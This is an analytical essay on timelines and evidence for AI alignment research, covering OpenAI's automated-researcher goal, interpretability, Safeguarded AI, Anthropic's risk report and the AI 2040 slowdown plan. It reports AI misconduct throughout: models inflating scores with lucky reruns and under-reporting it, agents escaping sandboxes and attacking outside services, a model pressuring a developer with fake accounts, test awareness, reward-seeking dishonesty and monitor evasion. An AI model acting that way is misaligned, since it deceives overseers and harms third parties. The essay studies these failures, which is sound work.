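Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a high score by luck. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all. METR (2026) had already detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

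Newer models did better, but the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution, and it still didn't match the original, so carrying out a good idea seems difficult for these models too.

The test may be too hard, because SDPO is a published success and most human ideas for new training methods fail. A fairer comparison would give a few human researchers the same task and 3,000 hours, and many of them might also achieve nothing. The test also covers only one task, and the two models in the main comparison were older than the Astra models OpenAI was using internally by August.

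But a different kind of test gave a similar result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors graded them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. These results don't refute OpenAI's claim to have an intern, but they do suggest that the step from intern to researcher is much larger than an 18-month gap implies.

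### Two pauses and a shelved model

Safety problems have also begun to affect the schedule. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken out of their test environment, compromised its research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

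These restrictions slowed OpenAI's research less than one might expect. On 7 August OpenAI restricted where staff could run Astra, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved most of it to other models, whose share of the chips rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

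The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent was supposed to practise searching an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped that run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI had announced stronger isolation and monitoring a month earlier, and Kahn (2026) concludes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that those improvements were insufficient.

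The second pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. By then OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than the previous model about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

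Shelving a finished model is costly, so OpenAI's decision to do it is good evidence that its alignment tests can affect a release. But the delay was short, as the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. That is short compared with the time left until the March 2028 deadline, which OpenAI kept after the first pause. But it is also about a third of the period from 20 July to 1 October. If OpenAI kept pausing its best models for a third of the time, it would lose about six months of work on them by the deadline.

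Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, expects safety to slow general AI progress, which he thinks will be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", Kahn reports. Companies now rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to monitor its behavior, and Pachocki thinks this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

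A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, therefore proposed shared capability limits that no developer could pass without showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They did not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. If the industry adopted such limits, meeting the March 2028 target would depend on safety evidence as well as research progress.

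### What reaching the March 2028 target would show

In the post that announced the intern, OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to get safely to aligned, full recursive self-improvement. This problem is close to the one it gave its Superalignment team four years to solve. That deadline, July 2027, is seven months away, and OpenAI is very unlikely to have a solution by then that convinces outside researchers.

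An automated AI researcher in March 2028 would at least provide something the 2023 plan needed. Alignment researchers write code, train models and analyse experiments much as other AI researchers do, so the system could probably do much of their work. Thousands of copies could then work on problems that a few hundred people work on now.

OpenAI's target does not require the AI researcher to be trustworthy. OpenAI says it wants to build the system safely and keep it under human supervision, but it hasn't published an alignment test that the system must pass before the target counts as met. A system that invented excellent training methods but exaggerated its safety results could satisfy most people's idea of an AI researcher.

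Exaggeration would also be harder to catch in alignment research. Epoch AI's staff could discount the lucky reruns because the task had a score, but there is no comparable score for whether a superintelligence would behave well once nobody could switch it off. If human experts have to check every result, and checking takes a fifth as long as producing the result by hand, research can go at most five times as fast, even if the AI does its part instantly.

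Some alignment work is much easier to check. People could plant hidden goals in a set of models and see whether the automated researcher's methods find them, which is essentially the last part of the Superalignment plan. They could also ask it to look for gaps like the one in September, then check each one it reports. An untrusted researcher could do a lot of good on such tasks if OpenAI could contain it.

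Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defences. He also says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. These views are compatible if the first automated researchers work mostly on safety and companies slow down while they do, but they conflict if those systems are used mainly to build their successors. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's alignment team did not get the computing power it was promised.

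A good result in March 2028 would therefore include a record of how OpenAI divided the computing power, and outside researchers' checks on the safety work. Without those, meeting the target would show that AI can do AI research but would provide little evidence about alignment. A miss would be encouraging if OpenAI had a capable automated researcher ready but held it back because it failed an alignment test.

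## Dated goals in alignment research

Like OpenAI's Superalignment team, Anthropic and a British government agency set timelines for alignment work. Anthropic set a goal for 2027, and the agency funded a programme of about four years. Both have since changed their plans.

### Why alignment has no agreed score

A company that wants better coding models can count how many bugs each one fixes. The equivalent for alignment is counting how often a model does something its developers would object to, but the worst failures may be very rare. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the usual 95% limit is three divided by the number of tests). On a million tasks a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure, and somebody would have to judge each result.

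Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and models can often recognize tests. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on its alignment tests but sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind later said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the case had influenced his plans.

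In a worse case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the model's internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

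Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic made real progress within months if the cause was training, but may have made none if it was test awareness. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but it is similarly unclear whether training or test awareness explains that improvement.

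Some safety work can be scheduled. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an automated system at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of success, and met the goal on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic judged the result itself, but otherwise this was a good milestone because it was defined in advance and used human performance as the standard. However, it concerned people misusing a model, and nobody has a comparable measure for what a model might do of its own accord.

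### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If it worked, researchers could look for deception directly instead of relying on tests, which reveal it only when a model deceives someone.

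Amodei had some reason for optimism. Progress had been blocked for a while because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers then found a way to pick out combinations of neurons that each correspond to one concept, and Anthropic identified more than 30 million of these in a medium-sized model. They also traced some of the steps between concepts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model first activated "Texas" and then "Austin". In a separate exercise, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

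But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. That forecast was at least three years later than his 2027 goal, though the goal was a little less demanding. He wanted to hurry because he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

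The goal is badly defined. "By 2027" could mean within the next four weeks or within the next thirteen months. "Most" is even harder to define, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Two teams could try to estimate the total by searching the same model independently. If one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, there are probably about 30, of which the teams have found 25. But this only works if the teams are equally likely to find any of the problems. Deception that their tools can't detect matters most, and it would be on neither list.

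On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities. For years it had mainly tried to explain networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic already uses the team's tools to help monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is hard to reconcile with meeting the goal of reliably detecting most problems. Anthropic will almost certainly miss that goal if the deadline is the start of 2027, and will probably miss it if the deadline is the end of that year.

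Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar shift in 2025, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two of the strongest teams in the field have independently given up on a complete explanation as their main aim, so a roadmap should not count on having one by any particular year.

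The more modest approach has produced useful tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One network writes a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, so the first learns to include whatever the second needs. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, a description can read well and still be wrong, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

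Such tools are becoming more necessary. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. An alignment method can therefore stop working after researchers have counted it as achieved, which rarely happens with a capability.

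### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, wanted safety guarantees that don't depend on understanding the network. In 2024 it launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that an AI system's safety could be quantified, as a nuclear power station's is.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out the three parts that such a guarantee needs: a world model, a specification and a verifier. For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model is a mathematical description of how the grid behaves, including the uncertainty in demand and weather. The specification states what must not happen, for example that the chance of a major blackout in any year must stay below one in 10,000. The AI proposes a way of running the grid, along with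 a proof that the proposal meets the specification in the world model. The verifier checks the proof, and the operators use the proposal only if it passes. They don't have to trust the AI, because a fairly simple program can check a proof that only a very capable AI could have found.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If there is a 1% chance that the engineers left out of it something that would cause a blackout, such as power lines sagging in extreme heat, the total risk could be just over 1%. That is about a hundred times the limit given in the proof, and a better proof would hardly reduce it.

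ARIA divided the work into three areas. One group of researchers would develop mathematical languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A second would train AI to use these tools, and a third would try out the results in fields such as energy and health care. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation for the second area, but in 2025 it dropped that award and expanded the work on mathematical tools.

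The change looks sensible, because commercial models have since proved some of the hardest theorems in mathematics, often in a form a computer can check. The programme now needs specially trained AI less for writing the proofs, so AI's faster-than-expected progress has helped it.

The other two parts are still difficult. Engineers can define a blackout, but nobody can write a formula for "do what the user intends" or build a world model of everyone a general assistant might affect. If the programme succeeds completely, Britain may get very safe AI for running grids and factories. That would be worth far more than £59 million, but it would barely change the odds of aligned AGI by 2051.

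### An approach with few dates

Google DeepMind mostly avoided dates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and problems that arise between many people and systems, and concentrates on the first two. It proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge answers they could not judge alone. The second is to treat the model as a possible adversary, limit its access and monitor what it does, so that a disaster need not follow if training fails.

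Shah and colleagues at DeepMind considered it plausible that very capable AI would exist by 2030 but were highly uncertain. They therefore favoured measures that developers could put in place quickly if they had to. This is reasonable when forecasts can move by two years in three months, but it means outsiders can't tell whether DeepMind is behind schedule.

A better milestone would tie each safeguard to a capability. For example, a company could promise not to let a model run its own experiments until independent testers have failed to get a harmful action past its monitors. The deadline would then come sooner if AI progressed faster than expected. Companies already have some rules of this kind, but these are weak commitments because the companies can change them by themselves. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for automated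 AI research among the changes since the previous report, though the update did not necessarily weaken the threshold.

### How well alignment can be shown today

The same report contains one of the most detailed public arguments that a company's models are safe enough. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It adds that its monitoring would probably catch much of what remained. It concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

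METR examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

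The limited capabilities of current models are a good reason to feel safe this year, but a roadmap to AGI should not rely on them, because AGI would remove those limits. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Anthropic will soon need much better evidence about what its models would do if they could misbehave without being caught or stopped.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions. Outside reviewers have since gained more access. For its November review, METR saw a wide range of other private data and had the right to say whether any of its findings depended on redacted material. At OpenAI, six people from the safety organisation Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine attempts to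 align or control them. They can publicly explain the limits of their access, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). This is progress on independent judging, but the judges still need a reliable test.

### Models that try to please the grader

An earlier experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows how a test can mislead. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to do what its developers want will behave the same as one that tries to get a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to make these aims conflict.

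*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models care about the grader by changing what they believed about its preferences. The researchers used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An AI wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and papers in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on versions with the preferences swapped. If the model cares about the grader, its behaviour should change when the grader's supposed preference changes.

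The first tests covered harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions of o3 sided more strongly with the grader, on average. Conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional European law produced much smaller changes, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to any authority.

The researchers then turned to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded:

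| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With a grader that rewards honesty, training reduced how often o3 broke its promise from 24% to 9%. But the late version's good behaviour depended heavily on the assumption that it was being graded on honesty. An ordinary honesty test could therefore suggest that training had made o3 more honest if the model made that assumption during the test.

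The study has important limits, most of which Højmark and colleagues point out. It covers one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the versions without safety training are not the ones OpenAI sold to customers. The trend was weak or mixed in two of the four main sets of coding tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 during a training course and found no such effect. Olmo's training may not produce the problem, or the fake documents may not have worked as well on it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times and warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

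Results from other models do provide some support. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. So reinforcement learning can make a model produce more of what its grader favours, but nobody knows how often this happens.

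If this is common, it undermines the usual remedy, which is to train a lying model to stop. A model optimizing for the grader's approval may learn only to avoid the particular lie that was caught. Its test score improves whether it has become honest or not, so success and well-hidden failure could look the same. That makes any date for "solving" alignment unusually hard to trust.

### Will AI do the research?

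Optimists argue that AI will do most of the work, which is a good answer to much of this. If AI made interpretability research ten times as fast, Amodei's five to ten years would become six to twelve months. AI already does some alignment work well. Anthropic's automated system matched hundreds of people at finding holes in the company's filters, and AI agents were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when they had Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translation tool. The 2023 Superalignment plan relied on the same idea, which is far more realistic now.

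But AI that speeds up alignment research will usually speed up capability research too. Amodei described interpretability and model intelligence as being in a race. If both go ten times as fast, the one that was behind still finishes second. Alignment research catches up only if companies give it a larger share of their AI researchers, if the work suits AI unusually well, or if governments slow capability research, as the AI Futures Project proposes in its plan to delay superintelligence.

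People also have to check the results. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 alignment findings, of which 20 are wrong in a way that matters, and human experts have time to check 50 at random. On average, the experts will find one of the 20 and miss 19. If the AI can predict which findings the experts are likely to check, and takes more care over those, the experts may find none.

AI could do the checking as well. If three AI checkers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, only one error in 1,000 gets past all of them. If the three are copies of one model with the same blind spot, as many as one error in ten could still get through. Using models from different companies would help, though they learn from much of the same text and often from similar graders.

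This worry applies even to a model that isn't plotting anything. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins last summer partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both problems when it released earlier models. A model that talks itself into the conclusion it was asked for would be a nuisance in most research fields, but in alignment research it could persuade a company to release a dangerous model.

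The objection is strongest where people can judge a result only by reading the argument for it, and much weaker for easily checked work, such as proofs or searches for planted flaws. A credible schedule would start AI on the easily checked work and allow far more time to work out how a model will behave once it no longer expects to be graded.

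## AI 2040: a plan to delay superintelligence

Slowing the rest of AI development is one way to give alignment research more time. *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is probably the most detailed proposal for doing so. In it, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues describe year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. They call this Plan A.

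Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the same scenario without a deal, so the delay is ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Larsen wants the development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as the authors think they really would. Readers therefore can't use the story to judge how likely the plan is to happen. It is more useful for checking whether the steps fit together.

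### From the 2028 election to 2040

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| From 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, stop all new training runs and declare their chips |
| Early 2030s | Companies resume training under inspection, with a ceiling on capability |
| Mid-2030s | The two governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts |
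| About 2040 | People hand some government powers to AIs, and superintelligence follows |

In AI 2040, a series of shocks like the release of Claude Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in spring 2026, makes American officials realise that they are losing control. They fear that China will overtake them if they slow down alone, so the new president proposes joint regulation.

In the scenario, the United States has a large lead in AI and in the chips that would extend it, so China accepts an enforced tie. *AI 2040* predicts strong opposition from the leading American AI companies, which have the most power to lose. But it assumes a wise American government and doesn't discuss how that government would overcome the opposition, according to an unofficial *Executive summary* that quotes much of the scenario.

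After long negotiations, existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba resume training in monitored data centres. The two governments raise the capability ceiling together, and people worldwide can use the resulting AIs.

By the mid-2030s in Plan A, millions or even billions of AIs are as good as top human experts, and the governments pause development at that level. AI 2040 estimates that without a deal, getting from this level to superintelligence would take only two months. Plan A extends that to about five years, which is probably its greatest benefit. Even five years may be too short. Alexander writes of spending about ten years on alignment at this level, until about 2045.

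### How the deal would work

Neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to check for itself. New chips are fairly easy to control, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors could trace the rest through sales records. "AI 2040" estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of them.

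The 1.5% of chips that inspectors could miss limits how long the deal can work. A country with ten million advanced chips could hide 150,000. AI 2040 calculates that a secret project with this share of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The deal has to last about eleven years, which leaves little margin if inspectors miss 5% instead. However, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that most chips break after about five years and that a secret project would struggle to replace them.

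Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Suppose two groups of chips each hold a copy of a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To train together, the groups might need to exchange two terabytes after every step, whereas a long answer to a user takes a few kilobytes. A device that limits the data passing between the groups can therefore allow ordinary use while blocking most large training runs. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from use. Reinforcement learning is harder to police because much of it consists of a model answering questions.

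A more intrusive device, a network tap, intercepts the data so that inspectors can analyse it. They could then rerun a random sample of the work on a computer they trust. If 1% of the work were illicit, rerunning 500 pieces would give them a better than 99% chance of finding at least one illicit piece. Engineers have built prototypes of both devices, but Alexander expects the full system to take another one to two years.

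Companies would also have to publish their training methods and let outsiders study their models, which "AI 2040" calls total research transparency. People everywhere could then spot a dangerous method, and no company or government could easily train a hidden bias into a model. Companies would still keep the parameters of their best models secret, because anyone who had them could remove the safeguards or use the model in a covert project.

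The authors also hope that publication will slow research, since a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals can copy. This is doubtful, because researchers like to publish and being first still has some value. Dean has conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

To deter cheating, each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips rather than let America have them. America would likewise destroy its own chips in Mongolia. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

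Without this threat, a deal that collapsed could leave the world in more danger than no deal at all. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piling up while people hold back a fire. Anyone who broke the deal in 2037 would have far more computing power than anyone had in 2029 and, as Davidson points out, could immediately use every method that companies had published but regulators had banned. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if the inspections and the deterrent are reliable.

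The deterrent is less reliable than the nuclear one it is modelled on. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the warning of a dangerous AI project might be an argument among experts, according to a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* The damage could also be unequal. Suppose the American and Chinese economies are the same size, and losing the data centres would cut American output by 60% and Chinese output by 30%. China's economy would end up 1.75 times as large as America's, so China might have a reason to trigger the destruction that was supposed to deter it.

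### What has to be true before each step

The authors are much more precise about chips than about alignment. Their main conditions are roughly these:

| Step | Condition | Could outsiders test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Resume training | Inspectors can see nearly all chips and what they are doing | Mostly |
| Raise the ceiling to top-expert level | AIs could not escape even if they tried | Partly, by attacking the safeguards |
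| Rely on AIs' alignment research | The AIs are not faking it | Only where people can check the results |
| Hand over some government powers | People are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned | No agreed test |
| Build superintelligence | The alignment method works for far more capable AI too | No agreed test |

Until the mid-2030s, the plan relies on keeping the AIs contained, whether or not they are aligned. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and report anything suspicious to people. Experts would keep trying to break the security, and researchers would build deliberately misaligned AIs to see what they could do. These are good tests because if an AI escapes during one, the ceiling is clearly too high.

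Alexander says the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, which seems too optimistic. For a two-terabyte model to take 20 years, no more than about three kilobytes a second could leak. Data centres that serve a whole economy would have to send out far more, so monitors would need to tell whether ordinary answers contained hidden pieces of the model.

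The condition for the handover is vaguer. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains the idea of a "basin of good deference". AIs are in this basin if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are more so. If each generation is a tenth less misaligned than the one before, about an eighth of the original misalignment remains after 20 generations. If each is a tenth more misaligned, there is nearly seven times as much. People would have to judge near the start which case they were in, when the difference was still small, and nobody knows how to measure it.

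The capability required for the handover is also poorly defined. The definition is almost circular, since it describes roughly the level at which AIs would be capable enough for a handover to work if they were also aligned.

The authors call their alignment roadmap a very rough draft, and they wrote it for a different situation, Plan C, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and uses that lead for safety work. They think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. Researchers would have far more time under Plan A, but they would still need a way to tell when they had succeeded.

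In the scenario, safety cases in 2037 show that the AIs can't have been lying all along. METR's review of Anthropic showed that today's evidence falls far short of that. Eleven years of work by people and AIs could produce much better evidence, but the authors can't yet say what it would look like.

After the handover, AIs would have the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders would still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows quickly in the story, but Alexander says this is only to keep the plot moving. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would wait until then. Following Plan A faithfully could therefore mean having no superintelligence by 2051.

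### Longer bans

AI 2040 expresses some sympathy for a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, but rejects it mainly on the grounds that the agreement would plausibly collapse within a decade or so and restart the race. For example, a treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 57% chance of lasting 11 years, a 36% chance of lasting 20, and an 8% chance of lasting 50.

*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, is closer to Plan S. They want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first ban AI that improves AI and AI that can break out of its environment, and license large training runs. They would then build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry and cheating. In the last phase, scientists would develop a science of intelligence and use it to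 build powerful AI that people could control.

The two plans differ mainly over how useful, and how dangerous, AIs just below superintelligence would be. Larsen and colleagues want vast numbers of them to work on alignment, while Miotti and colleagues would rather build the institutions and science first. *A Narrow Path* is safer if such AIs would escape or produce misleading research, but worse if people can't solve alignment without them. It also leaves little time within a 25-year roadmap, since a 20-year ban that started in 2029 would end in 2049.

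Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, also doubts that AIs can do the research. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares predicts that people working with AIs on alignment would converge on wrong answers. But he thinks trying Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

Another proposal is to destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years even if the treaty failed. One member of the group replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. But a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much bigger advantage in a world with few other chips.

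### Would governments agree?

Many critics reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that adopting the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on triggers that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the triggers never to be met. This is a sensible way to handle the disagreement, but Mowshowitz doubts that people would stick to it, because they have rushed past earlier red lines almost without noticing.

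Politicians who accept the danger might still choose something simpler. One reader of the announcement argues that taking over the AI companies would be easier to sell to voters than a deal with China, and that American law already allows it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that nationalisation would not be the best option, but also that a president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act. This lends some support to the reader's argument, since a frightened president might use that power before attempting a treaty.

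China might refuse too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. If China doesn't expect to lose, it might not accept extremely intrusive inspections. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Chinese leaders might also fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more. That is fair, but both countries have to want the deal at the same time.

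Inspectors can't verify a government's intentions by counting its computers. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. This would be very valuable, but it would also undermine safety checks, which rely on a model staying the same after testing. Chinese regulators think the method is fine and American regulators want to ban it, even though both sides can see all the research. The two presidents threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban.

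The critical essay objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying the data centres. The author who replied said the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. The lack of a procedure is a serious gap, because leaders are unlikely to put much of their economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would resolve disputes.

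### Cheaper AI

Controls on large data centres work only while dangerous AI needs large data centres. At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, better chips and algorithms together divide the cost of a given result by 4.5 each year. A training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $300 in ten years. If regulators slowed the gains from algorithms from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, the run would cost about $1.3 million, which many small companies could afford if they could get the chips.

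One commenter therefore wants to restrict the spread of new methods, the opposite of total transparency. The author who replied was open to this but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials shared a secret, highly efficient method, either government could run it covertly. Another reply was that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, so a small group would gain less than the price calculation suggests.

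Another worry is that the approved AIs would find the shortcut to superintelligence themselves. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post thinks that millions of expert-level AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. "AI 2040" proposes that regulators keep publicly released AIs bad at AI research. This would help if an AI can be made excellent at alignment research but poor at other AI research, though the two overlap a great deal.

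### Privacy and the cost of waiting

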